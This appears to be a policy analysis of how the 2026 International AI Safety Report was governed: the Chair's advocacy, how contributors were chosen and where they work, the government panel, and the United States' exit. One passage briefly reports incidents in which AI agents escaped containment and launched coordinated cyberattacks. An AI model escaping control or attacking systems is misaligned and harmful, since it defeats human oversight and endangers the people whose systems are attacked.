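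He had also taken a public position on AI risk before the UK appointed him in November 2023. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In 2025 the Chair founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop AI systems that are safe by design. The first edition lists his affiliations as the Université de Montréal and Mila, and the 2026 edition adds LawZero. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

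Bengio made his clearest policy demands after the 2026 edition. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, he said that governments should license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He called for compulsory liability insurance, and for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. He also wanted international agreements to guarantee technical solutions, and he accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate".

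### Can an advocate chair a neutral report?

The objection to this arrangement is that the report must be neutral on policy, yet its Chair campaigns for particular policies and has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The report could help the case for licensing without recommending it. If it concentrates on the most severe risks and finds existing safeguards weak, readers may conclude that governments should intervene. LawZero is a more specific concern, because its case for a new kind of safe AI becomes stronger if present methods look inadequate.

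The first reply is that the rules forbid recommendations and require the writers to present disagreements objectively and to be open about contributors' interests. Both full editions have kept to the ban on recommendations. The requirement on interests has had less effect. The reports list each contributor's affiliations, so a reader can see that Bengio works at LawZero, but the rules include no procedure for handling a conflict of interest. The IPCC, by contrast, publishes a detailed policy on this.

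The disclaimer separates Bengio's opinions from the report's findings. In the interim report and the first edition, the wording was that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair". The 2026 edition has "does not necessarily represent", which is weaker but probably more accurate, since a Chair who approves every sentence is likely to agree with most of them. Neither wording can show that his opinions had no effect on the report's content.

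The contributors are a better safeguard. More than 100 people worked on the 2026 edition, including Senior Advisers with very different views on AI risk, such as Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many predictions of catastrophe. Bengio chose the writers and Senior Advisers, but the rules require him to publish their names. They also share the credit for the report, so misrepresenting the evidence could damage their reputations. Governments, not Bengio, chose the panel members.

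The text provides some evidence that these checks work. The 2026 edition states that current AI systems lack the capabilities for a loss of human control, and it warns policymakers about acting too early as well as too late. Less than eight months later, Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that governments must act now. He was partly responding to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. But the report also gave much more space to uncertainty than he did when speaking for himself.

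The evidence that the Chair's advocacy influenced the report's scope is mixed. In the speech he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. The 2026 edition has sections on the first two but not the third, and it dropped the first edition's section on market concentration, the closest subject. If he had been shaping the report around his own campaign, he would hardly have made that cut. Yet the narrower focus on emerging risks moved the report as a whole closer to the dangers that concern him most, and it left human rights, which Ireland had pressed for, to other assessments.

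The rules and the contributors therefore protect the report fairly well against a Chair who wanted to insert a policy recommendation or misstate a finding, because many people would notice. They protect it less against a gradual shift in emphasis. Seoighe complained about tone, the kind of judgement that a Chair's own outlook is likely to influence most, though the complaint was not aimed at Bengio personally.

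## The writers and senior advisers

Thirty-three people drafted the 2026 edition under Bengio's leadership, and he chose another 24 as Senior Advisers to guide and review their work. Official descriptions credit the edition to "over 100" experts, but most of them commented on the text rather than wrote it. If the contributors are the main check on a Chair with strong opinions, it matters who they are, where they work and how far they disagree with him and with each other.

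### The writing team

Bengio and colleagues list the writers in four layers:

- The two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, head the team together with the Chair and the chapter leads.
- The three chapter leads are Maksym Andriushchenko, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray. The edition has three chapters, so each of them presumably took one.
- The four core writers are Shalaleh Rismani, Conor McGlynn, Nestor Maslej and Philip Fox.
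- The writing group has 24 members, who draft material on the subjects they specialise in.

It is unclear how a core writer's job differs from that of a writing group member. The title "core writer" suggests a larger share of the work, but the preprint's author list mixes the two groups in alphabetical order. People's roles also change between publications. Andriushchenko and Bucknall were in the writing group for the second Key Update, about two months before the 2026 edition named them as chapter leads.

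The best description of how a section gets written is Mila's *Call for applications* for the interim report, from early 2024. It invited researchers to draft one or more sections of one to ten pages each, for pay and co-authorship. The work would take one to two weeks full-time in March 2024. Each writer would review the literature, ask experts for comments and revise the section after the government panel and others had read it. "Central writers" would then edit the section, and its original writer would check the result. Applicants had to be close to finishing a doctorate, or have equivalent experience, and could not work for a commercial company.

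The 2026 team seems to have divided the work in a similar way. Stephen Casper, a final-year doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the section on technical safeguards. He also drew a diagram for the first chapter of the stages of building an AI system, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Casper and Clare described the process on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, transcribed in StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026). When the conversation turned to cyberattacks, Clare regretted that the colleague responsible for that section was absent. That colleague was evidently Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI.

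The edition's 16 sections had 28 core writers and writing group members, or fewer than two per section on average. One specialist can therefore strongly influence a first draft, although the lead writers, chapter leads and reviewers all see it afterwards.

Clare also said on the podcast that Mila contracts all the writers. This separates them somewhat from the UK government, but not from the Chair, who founded Mila.

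The two lead writers have different employers and probably different networks. Prunkl works at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. Clare is listed as "Independent", but he was previously research manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. According to his GovAI profile, his career has been in policy research rather than computer science. He studied international cooperation, conflict and the geopolitics of AI, worked at the United Nations, and has a master's degree in natural resource sciences.

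One of the report's own writers has criticised the edition's central idea, the "evidence dilemma". Clare told the podcast that Prunkl would be annoyed if he did not point out that it is not actually a dilemma, because governments can produce more evidence as well as act early or wait. He described the report as one way of producing that evidence. The published text still uses the term.

### The advisers to the Chair

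During the planning phase, from February to July 2025, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, was Special Adviser to the Chair, and Sören Mindermann of Mila was Scientific Adviser. Both then became consultants to the report team.

Privitera and Mindermann already knew the process well. The Social Science Research Council's catalogue entry for the first edition lists them right after Bengio, and Mindermann was the contact for Mila's 2024 call for writers. The 2026 preprint lists them last among its authors, which fits their move from running the work to advising on it. They provided some continuity as new lead writers took over the drafting.

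Their advice probably mattered most before July, while the team was still deciding what the edition should cover. Bengio did not record who proposed the narrower scope, so it is impossible to tell how much these two contributed to that decision.

### What the Senior Advisers do

Under the 2024 rules, the senior advisers' job was to provide "direction, advice, and support to the writing group", in the UK government's words. They also reviewed the combined draft, so they could comment on the balance of the whole text as well as on individual claims.

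It is less certain how much weight their comments carried. The edition does not rank its reviewers, but Casper said that the writers had no obligation to accept comments from governments or companies, but did have to take in feedback from some people with formal roles, including advisers. He was speaking loosely, and no published rule requires writers to take in that feedback. Still, a writer would find it harder to ignore a Senior Adviser whom the Chair had personally chosen than a company whose products the section discussed.

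Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, brings expertise in how AI systems learn. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on the foundations of artificial intelligence. He also knows the industry from inside. According to Fortune, he sold a company to Google in 2013 and left Google ten years later to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

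Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. He has also written extensively about automation, wages and inequality, which are directly relevant to the edition's section on labour markets. Hinton can judge whether a model is likely to be able to do a task, but an economist is needed to assess whether employers will then replace workers and what will happen to wages.

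The other advisers come from a wide range of fields:

- Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and has long argued that people could lose control of very capable systems.
- Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation.
- Arvind Narayanan directs a centre on information technology policy at Princeton, according to Princeton SPIA, the university's school of public affairs.
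- Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, works on the relationship between science, technology and society, and is a former deputy director of the White House science office.
- John McDermid, of the University of York, is an engineer who specialises in systems whose failure could kill people.

### What a name on the list means

The people listed as Senior Advisers agreed to advise and had the chance to comment on the full draft. Because they share the credit for the report, a prominent researcher who thought it badly wrong would have good reason to withdraw.

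An adviser's name on the list does not show that they agree with any particular finding. Under the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups". It would therefore be wrong to cite the labour market section as Acemoglu's opinion, or the section on loss of control as personally approved by Hinton. The list also does not show how much work anyone did, and an adviser who sent 50 comments would have the same entry as one who sent a single approving email.

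Nelson and another Senior Adviser, Lee Tiedrich, took part in a session at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Nelson said that she remained involved because the report, under Bengio, covered a broad set of risks. She mentioned the loss of human autonomy, manipulation and anxiety about jobs, and argued that the greatest danger to democracy came from such harms compounding one another. Her support therefore seems to depend partly on the report's scope, and she might withdraw it if that scope narrowed further.

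Susan Leavy, the adviser from University College Dublin, instead said in the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026) that the main message was that AI capabilities were increasing rapidly while people did not really understand the effects of handing over mental tasks and social contact to AI. Both women supported the report in public, but each emphasised the part closest to her own concerns.

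### How many experts there were

Sixty people outside the panel had a formal role in the report's content, and the panel's 32 nominees bring the total to 92. The preprint that Bengio and colleagues posted on 24 February 2026 also has 92 authors, and their names match the published lists group by group.

| Group | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Lead writers, chapter leads, core writers and writing group | 33 | 34 |
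| Advisers to the Chair | 2 | 36 |
| Senior Advisers | 24 | 60 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 92 |
| Secretariat | 14 | 106 |
| Informal reviewers | 71 | 177 |

The count passes 100 only if it includes people who are not on the author list. Adding the Secretariat gives 106, which fits "over 100" well, but its 14 staff have administrative jobs and nine of them work for a UK government body, so they are not obviously "independent experts". Adding the 71 informal reviewers instead gives 163. Most of these reviewers are specialists who read particular sections, such as the labour economist David Autor, and "independent experts" describes them better.

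The edition does not explain which groups the figure of "over 100" covers. The figure may have carried over from the first edition, whose abstract gave a total of 100 experts in an almost identical sentence. If it includes the informal reviewers, "over 100" is true but rather low. Clare did not know the exact number of reviewers but put it in the hundreds, which would also include unnamed staff at the companies and civil society organisations that commented.

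Calling all these people authors is a bigger mistake than miscounting them. The law blog Inside Privacy noted that the report was presented as "authored by over 100 AI experts". The phrase came from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, which announced an edition "authored by a diverse group of over 100 independent experts" and backed by the panel. If the panel is separate from the authors, as that sentence implies, only 60 people remain, not counting reviewers. The UK government had likewise described the first edition as "written by 100 AI experts", a number that explicitly included the government nominees.

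The preprint lists Senior Advisers and panel members as authors, although they advise on the text and do not draft it. Informal reviewers are not on the author list.

Tobin South led the first edition's sections on privacy, according to the MIT Media Lab, where he was a researcher. The 2026 edition dropped privacy as a subject and lists him only as an informal reviewer. Colleagues can also have different roles in the same edition. The Carnegie Endowment's page for the 2026 edition names two of its fellows, Scott Singer and Jane Munga, as the authors, although Singer was in the writing group and Munga was a Senior Adviser.

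The preprint's abstract adds to the confusion by attributing "full discretion over the report's content" to all the experts who contributed, just after mentioning the panel's nominees. Read literally, it implies that government nominees shared control of the text. The main text gives that discretion to the writing team alone, and it is more reliable because it agrees with the description of the review process and with Clare's account.

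### Where the writers work

Bengio and colleagues call the writing team "diverse". The 2026 edition gives each writer's organisation but no country, so the table below, which excludes Bengio, assigns each writer to the country where their organisation is mainly based.

| Country | Universities | Research institutes and public agencies | AI safety, AI policy and extreme-risk organisations | General think tanks | Total |
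|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not classified | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 33 |

Three writers do not fit the columns. Clare and Girish Sastry are independent, and the edition does not make clear what kind of organisation Raymond Douglas's Telic Research is or where it is based.

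Universities employ the largest group on the 33-person team, but not a majority. Other members' employers include a British government research funder and a Beijing organisation. No member is listed under a company that develops general-purpose AI.

The claim of diversity is weak geographically. Of the 30 writers with a country in the table, 22 work for organisations in the United States or the United Kingdom. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng, works for an organisation outside Europe and North America: Concordia AI, which the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes as an independent organisation focused on AI safety and governance. No writer is listed under an organisation in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, or South or South-East Asia.

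An employer's address is an imperfect guide, because a researcher at Stanford may have grown up in Nigeria or spent years studying India. Munga, for instance, counts as American by this method but works on technology policy in Africa. Still, the gap is too wide for such cases to close it entirely.

The Senior Advisers are spread somewhat more widely. About half work in the United States or the United Kingdom, and four are based outside Europe and North America: Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang in China, Teresa Ludermir in Brazil and Alvaro Soto in Chile. The panel is broader still, with nominees from countries such as Kenya, India and Indonesia. Countries with no one on the writing team are therefore mostly represented, if at all, by people who can comment on the text but do not draft it.

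Recruitment may explain part of this. Mila's 2024 call encouraged applications from citizens of countries with little voice in AI policy, but it also required links to leading academic programmes or AI civil society organisations, which are concentrated in a few rich countries. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, the 2024 paper behind the Carnegie Endowment's proposal for two separate bodies, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote that the UK-led report had achieved a great deal quickly but had a "limited set of stakeholders". The paper's lead authors worked at the endowment and at GovAI. Both institutions had a writer on the 2026 team, but including critics of this kind does not make the team less Anglo-American.

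In the table, nine of the 33 writers, a little over a quarter, come from organisations concerned with severe AI risks. One might also object that this is too many. Two of the nine are borderline cases, because Epoch AI mainly measures trends in computing and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on several kinds of extreme risk. Without those two, the share is about a fifth.

The table could understate this group's influence, because some university researchers share its interests. Casper, for example, belongs to MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Clare came from GovAI, and the KIRA Center supplied both a core writer and one of the Chair's two special advisers. SaferAI, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience each had a writer on the team and also reviewed the draft as civil society organisations, so their reviews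 were not entirely external.

There is no agreed share of safety specialists that a report on AI safety should have, but a quarter does not seem excessive, since their organisations produce much of the research on loss of control and dangerous capabilities that the report has to assess. Their share would be more of a concern if they all agreed and nobody on the team challenged them, but some contributors have publicly rejected assumptions common among these specialists.

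### How far the contributors disagree

Hinton and Narayanan, both Senior Advisers, disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity once it becomes superintelligent. In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported Hinton's view that people are creating new beings that will soon be much smarter than humans.

Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor, who was in the 2026 writing group, reject that picture. They argue that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They expect it to have a large impact, but they object to utopian and catastrophic forecasts because both treat AI as if it were "a separate species".

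Much of the dispute is about timing. Kapoor defended the "normal technology" view in a public debate with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who was one of the edition's informal reviewers. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland and his co-authors predicted that within two years AI would be able to replace people in the vast majority of economically productive tasks. Kapoor expected the effects to appear over decades. If Lifland is right, governments have almost no time to prepare for systems that could escape human control, whereas Kapoor's view would let them watch how people use AI and correct their policies as they go.

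The two sides also want different things from governments. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) set out the disadvantages of responding to new technology with exceptional measures, such as restrictions on what companies may release, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They preferred to make society more resilient, although they accepted that governments had been reluctant to invest in this. Four months later, Bengio asked the UN Security Council for licensing of frontier AI, a restriction of that kind. The adviser and the writer he had chosen therefore opposed one of his main policies, or at least the reasoning behind it.

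The 2026 edition accommodates these positions by stating that progress up to 2030 could slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Hinton, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lifland could all accept that statement. It is accurate about the uncertainty, but a policymaker cannot tell from it which future most contributors consider likely.

At the India summit, Bengio argued for a large and varied group. He said that "each of us can be personally biased", including himself, and that members of a group could stop one another from making claims they could not defend. The report's writers and senior advisers are well equipped to do this on the speed and severity of AI risk, because they include serious researchers who would object to exaggeration in either direction. They are less likely to catch a statement that is true of Britain or the United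 States but not of Kenya or Indonesia. A panel member might notice the mistake, but only after the writers had drafted the text.

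## The Expert Advisory Panel and the absence of the United States

Governments and international organisations picked the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, unlike the writers and Senior Advisers, who were picked by Bengio. For the 2026 edition the panel had 32 members, one each from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, had held a seat since the panel began and commented on drafts of this edition, but it is missing from the final list.

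### How members join the panel

Each participating country chooses one nominee for the panel. The rules that the UK government published in 2024 require no qualification in AI, set no term of office and give the Chair no power to reject a nominee. The Secretariat works with governments to form the panel. The rules also call for a review of the membership after each AI safety summit, but do not specify who should carry it out or what would justify a change.

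Attendance at the Bletchley Park summit largely determined which countries could nominate a panel member. In November 2023 the UK government announced that the panel would represent the countries attending the summit and "other partner countries". New Zealand seems to be the only country that joined as a partner, since it has a seat but is on neither list of attendees. No other country appears to have joined since, despite later summits in Seoul and Paris.

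Twenty-nine of the UN's 193 member states have a nominee on the panel. The EU and six of its member states hold seven of the 32 seats. Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico) have three each. A government that the UK did not invite in 2023 has no nominee, however much AI affects its people, and the closest it has to one is the UN's representative.

### What members do

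The 2024 rules require at least two panel meetings while a report is being prepared, and members comment on the drafts. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many meetings the panel held for the 2026 edition. Two would be very few for a 220-page text, so members presumably gave most of their advice in writing.

Panel members do not draft the text, choose the writers or vote on the result. Members who still object at the end can at most have a dissent noted, and it is uncertain whether they had even that right for the 2026 edition.

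Panel members' remaining duty is to promote the findings at home after publication. The UK government does not specify how, and nobody publishes an account of what each member did.

South Korea is one of the panel countries where the report was promoted. The Korea Development Institute, a state-funded think tank, described an event there with the lead writer Stephen Clare. Myuhng-Ju Kim, who heads the Korea AI Safety Institute, announced a Korean edition of the report. His institute had matched 26 cases from Korean companies and public bodies to the report's framework, on subjects such as technical safeguards and preventing false output.

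But this work came from the safety institute, and KDI did not mention the country's panel member. Promotion probably depends more on whether a country has an organisation with the staff and money to do it than on the nominee's personal efforts. Some promotion also happens centrally. In February 2025 the UK government added translations of the first edition's executive summary to the report's web page in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official UN languages other than English.

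### "Technical feedback only"

The contributors' page of the 2026 edition states that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy or regulatory approach. The equivalent page of the first edition does not include this wording. The wording seems to have first appeared in the first Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, and the second Key Update repeated it a month later.

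Bengio and colleagues do not define "technical". Presumably members commented on the science, for example by pointing out a missing study or an overconfident claim, and did not comment on policy. That would cover most of what a reviewer does, but not easily the complaint about tone that the Irish member made in the interim report, or his request for more on human rights.

The phrase is also hard to reconcile with the panel's role in deciding what the report covers. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian think tank, describes the panel as shaping the scope as well as reviewing drafts, and Bengio had thanked members of the first panel for doing so. Whether to include privacy or copyright is partly a scientific question, because some subjects have better evidence than others, but it's mostly a judgement about what governments need to know.

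The phrase is probably better understood as a statement about responsibility. If an official from a country with no AI law suggests a correction to a passage on safety rules in other countries, somebody might take her government's name on the contributors' page as support for such rules. The disclaimer lets her correct the passage without committing her government. It also helps protect the writers from the suspicion that governments bargained over the findings, and is more credible than the claim on the first edition's web page that governments had no influence over the content.

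Nobody has publicly explained why the wording was added at that time. In October 2025 the United States was still on the panel, by the official count, and a disclaimer of this kind might have reassured a government that disliked international rules on AI. If the Secretariat added it to keep the United States involved, the attempt failed. The disclaimer would have been equally useful to the other 29 on the panel.

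### How the count changed

The panel started with 32 members and had 32 again in 2026, but the totals are made up differently.

| Document | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and first panel, February 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| First edition, January 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | 33 |
| Panel list, July 2025 | 30, two without a nominee | EU, OECD, UN | 33 seats |
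| Key Updates, October and November 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | 33 |
| 2026 edition, February 2026 | 29 | EU, OECD, UN | 32 |

The first row counts the EU among the 31 summit nominees in the rules, because the UK government's press release of the same day counted 30 nations, the EU and the UN. The UK government gave the same membership in the May 2024 interim report. The OECD had joined by the first edition, raising the total to 33, and the loss of the United States brought it back to 32.

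Bengio's foreword to the 2026 edition refers to experts nominated by "over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations". That is correct, because 29 countries and three organisations make 32. "More than 30 countries" would be wrong, as it was for the first edition. The executive summary is easier to misread, because it refers to "more than 30 countries and international organisations" and then gives the three organisations as examples, so a reader could take the 30 to cover only the countries. The abstract on Bengio's website is clearer, because it gives the number of nations as 29 and names the three organisations separately.

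Combining countries and organisations in one figure also makes the American departure harder to see. Both Key Updates gave the number of countries separately, as 30. If the 2026 edition had done the same, anyone comparing the documents would have noticed that a country was missing. The combined figure may not have been intended to hide this, since the UK government's web page for the first edition described the nominees as coming from "33 countries and intergovernmental organisations" before the United States left.

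IISD's summary of the 2026 edition miscounts the countries on the panel. It names 28 because it leaves out the United Kingdom as well as the United States. It also wrongly describes all 28 as participants in the 2023 summit, which New Zealand did not attend.

### Who sits on the panel

The 2026 edition names the countries and organisations but refers readers to the report's website for the members' names. The UK government's list of 4 July 2025 gives both names and jobs. It shows what kind of person governments choose, though it is not the final membership, since two seats were vacant and the United States later left. Sorted by job title, the 31 members on the list fall into four groups.

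| Where they work | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, public agencies, official advisory bodies and intergovernmental organisations | 20 | Mona Nemer, Chief Science Advisor of Canada; Denise Wong of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| Universities and research institutes | 7 | Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras |
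| Companies | 2 | Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony, for Japan; José Ramón López Portillo of LobsterTel, for Mexico |
| Other bodies | 2 | Hammam Riza of KORIKA, an Indonesian research and innovation body; Crystal Rugege of Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution |

Lee Kyoung Mu, the Korean member, counts as an academic here, although the list calls him "Technical Adviser to the Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy". That is the exact title of Nigeria's nominee, Olubunmi Ajala, and somebody evidently copied it into the wrong row. In the first edition, the UK government listed Lee under the department of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University.

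About two-thirds of the members therefore worked for governments or public bodies, or advised them. The 2026 edition describes everyone who guided it as "independent experts", but that description fits much of the panel poorly. Nemer and Wong may well give their honest scientific opinion, but a serving official cannot easily contradict her own government's position in an international process. The professors have more freedom, though each still got the seat through a government.

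Officials know which questions ministers ask and can take the findings directly to policymakers. Guillaume Avrin, France's nominee, can do this from inside the government because he is the country's national coordinator for AI. A machine learning specialist might find more errors in the draft but lack that access.

The two business nominees show how freely governments can choose. Mila's 2024 call for writers excluded employees of commercial companies, but a government can nominate a serving executive to the panel. If Japan kept Kitano on, his seat was Sony's only formal connection to the text, since Sony is not among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. He represented Japan, not Sony, but the rules contain no procedure for conflicts between their interests.

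Membership was fairly stable in the first half of 2025. In July, 27 of the 33 seats were held by the same people as in the first edition. Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the OECD and the United States had changed their nominees, while Australia and the Philippines had yet to name new ones. Most members had therefore already seen how Bengio and the writers handled comments on a full report.

Australia later chose Liming Zhu to succeed Bronwyn Fox of the University of New South Wales. Zhu's research covers AI engineering, privacy and cybersecurity, according to *Liming Zhu*, his profile at CSIRO, the national science agency. The seat was still empty in early July, the last month of the planning phase, so Zhu probably joined too late to have much influence on the scope but in time to comment on the text. The same applies to the Philippines, which is also on the final list.

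### How the United States left

The United States attended the Bletchley Park summit and is on both lists of participants. The UK government, which hosted the summit, emphasised US participation. Its press release for the Declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), mentions the United States, the EU and China in its first line about the countries taking part. When the UK announced the panel three months later, the opening summary named only a few members, again including the United States.

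The first edition lists Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American member. His listing is weak evidence of what the present administration thinks of the report, because work on that edition finished while Joe Biden was still president. It came out nine days after Donald Trump took office.

In February 2025 the new administration declined to sign the final statement of the Paris summit, but by July it had replaced Khan on the panel with Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the same department. Warren oversees legal and policy issues related to AI and emerging technologies, according to her official profile, the US Department of Commerce's *Abby Warren*. Australia and the Philippines had empty seats at the time, so the United States could have left its own empty without attracting much attention. The appointment suggests that at least part of the administration meant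 to take part.

The second Key Update, which the UK government published on 25 November 2025, still put the panel at 30 countries, a total that must include the United States. The sentence giving that total is nearly identical to one in the October update, so the Secretariat may have reused it. If the count was accurate, the United States left within the next ten weeks, around the time the writers were finishing the report.

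The 2026 edition appeared on 3 February 2026 with 29 countries. That day, Bengio confirmed to a journalist that the United States had declined to back it. He said the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one, and that wider international agreement would be better. The Commerce Department did not respond to the journalist's request for comment.

### Why it declined

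Neither Bengio nor the US government has given a reason, and the American comments on the drafts are not public. Officials may have objected to something in the text, or the administration may not have wanted its name on another international document.

The United States took part while the report was in draft and left once officials could see roughly what it would contain, which gives some support to the idea that it objected to the content. But a government that disliked a few passages could have stayed and pressed for different wording, asked for its dissent to be noted, or relied on the disclaimer, which already separates the report from the views of the governments that supported it. The edition also recommends no policies, so it gave a government little to reject outright.

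A general retreat from international bodies fits more of the evidence. In January 2026 the United States left both the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. On 12 February, nine days after the report came out, it asked for a recorded vote when the UN appointed its own scientific panel on AI, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a notice from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). The AI report required far less of the United States than the climate agreement did, so an objection to the report's particular terms is a less likely explanation.

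This explanation is incomplete, because an administration that opposed all such projects would probably not have nominated Warren and then let officials comment on drafts. Perhaps the Commerce Department handled the technical work on its own authority, and someone more senior was asked whether the country's name could appear on the finished report and refused. This is a guess, but it would explain both the participation and the exit.

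The report's subject may also have counted against it, since JD Vance preferred to talk about opportunities rather than safety at the Paris summit. American officials kept to similar themes afterwards. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, describes a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026 in which the United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. Those priorities differ from the report's, but her remarks were not about the report. No American official appears to have explained the decision since.

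### What backing the report involves

In its announcement, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report described the edition as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" with nominees from countries and international organisations. Press coverage shortened this to a report backed by countries, which is a larger claim than backing by a panel of nominees.

No published rule requires a government to endorse anything. The 2024 rules do not provide for a signature, a vote of acceptance or a deadline for leaving. So when Bengio said that the United States had declined to sign, he probably meant that it did not agree to appear on the contributors' page.

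A government can support the report to different degrees by nominating a panel member, having its nominee comment on drafts, and letting its name appear in the finished document. The United States did the first two but not the third. Bengio described this as not signing, so in practice a government counts as "backing" the report only if it is on the final list.

The American case makes the list slightly more informative than the rules alone would suggest, because it shows that a government could leave at a late stage and that the Secretariat would remove it. If every government had stayed on automatically, the list would show only that 29 governments had nominated somebody at some point. The others either confirmed that they wished to stay or saw no reason to leave. Bengio's reference to signing suggests that somebody asked them, but no description of that step has been published. In either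 case, a government could stay on the list and still disagree with much of the text.

Two governments went further and supplied forewords to the edition by Bengio and colleagues. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, called the report "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government was about to host the summit, praised its practical approaches to risk, such as model evaluations, but he also seems to have described the report in terms of his own government's priorities. He called measures such as fair access to computing power and data essential, although the report does not recommend them. He also wrote that it reviews the concentration of power, though none of its sections is about that.

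### What changed without the United States

There is no sign that the American exit changed any finding. The United States had commented before it left, and the writers may have adopted some of its suggestions. They may also have removed a compromise it had wanted after it left. Outsiders cannot check either possibility without the comments or the successive drafts. Bengio attributed the edition's narrower scope to consultation, and nothing published connects that change with the United States.

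The report still drew on plenty of American expertise among its writers and Senior Advisers. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and American research organisations such as RAND also reviewed the draft, so there were many chances to catch factual mistakes about American companies or laws.

Unlike these people, the US government could have drawn on classified information about cyberattacks and weapons, and on its own staff's tests of AI models. Warren and her colleagues probably would not have shared much of this, since the report cites published research. They could perhaps have helped in a more modest way, by telling the writers when public evidence was misleading.

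The effect on the report's political weight is larger. The first edition's panel included both the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI. This was unusual, and it let ministers in any country present the text as common ground between the two. Neither government had formally accepted the report, but their joint presence signalled goodwill. The 2026 panel includes China but not the United States. The writers still come mostly from American and British institutions, so the edition cannot reasonably be called a Chinese document, but it can no longer be cited as evidence that the two governments accept the same account of the risks.

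The absence also means that the United States, unlike the countries on the panel, has no nominee who is supposed to promote the findings at home after publication. Members of Congress can still read the report, and American contributors such as Stephen Casper can explain it. But an official who wants to use it inside the administration would be citing a document that her own government declined to support. This does more harm in the United States than it would in any other country, because the US government has the most direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and several of the other companies whose systems the report describes.

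The episode is more encouraging for the report's independence. Under the IPCC's rules, an equally determined government could have held up the summary until the wording changed. Here, the United States could only leave, and the edition came out on schedule. But the report's rules also make leaving easy. The United States did not have to give a reason, publish an objection or identify any sentence it thought was wrong, so the writers and other countries' policymakers could learn nothing about the quality of the science from its decision.

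## How drafts were reviewed and who ran the process

The American officials who commented on the 2026 edition were among many reviewers. Besides the panel and the Senior Advisers, the report lists 71 individuals and 48 organisations that reviewed drafts. The organisations include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The UK government paid for the writers and employed most of the staff who ran the process. Neither the companies nor the government had the right to decide the wording, but outsiders have few ways to find out what either changed.

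### From early drafts to the final text

Specialists from outside the team first read early drafts on their own fields. They were probably most of the 71 people the edition lists as "informal reviewers". That list includes Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, psychologists who study misinformation. They would be natural readers for the section on manipulation, but the list does not match reviewers to sections.

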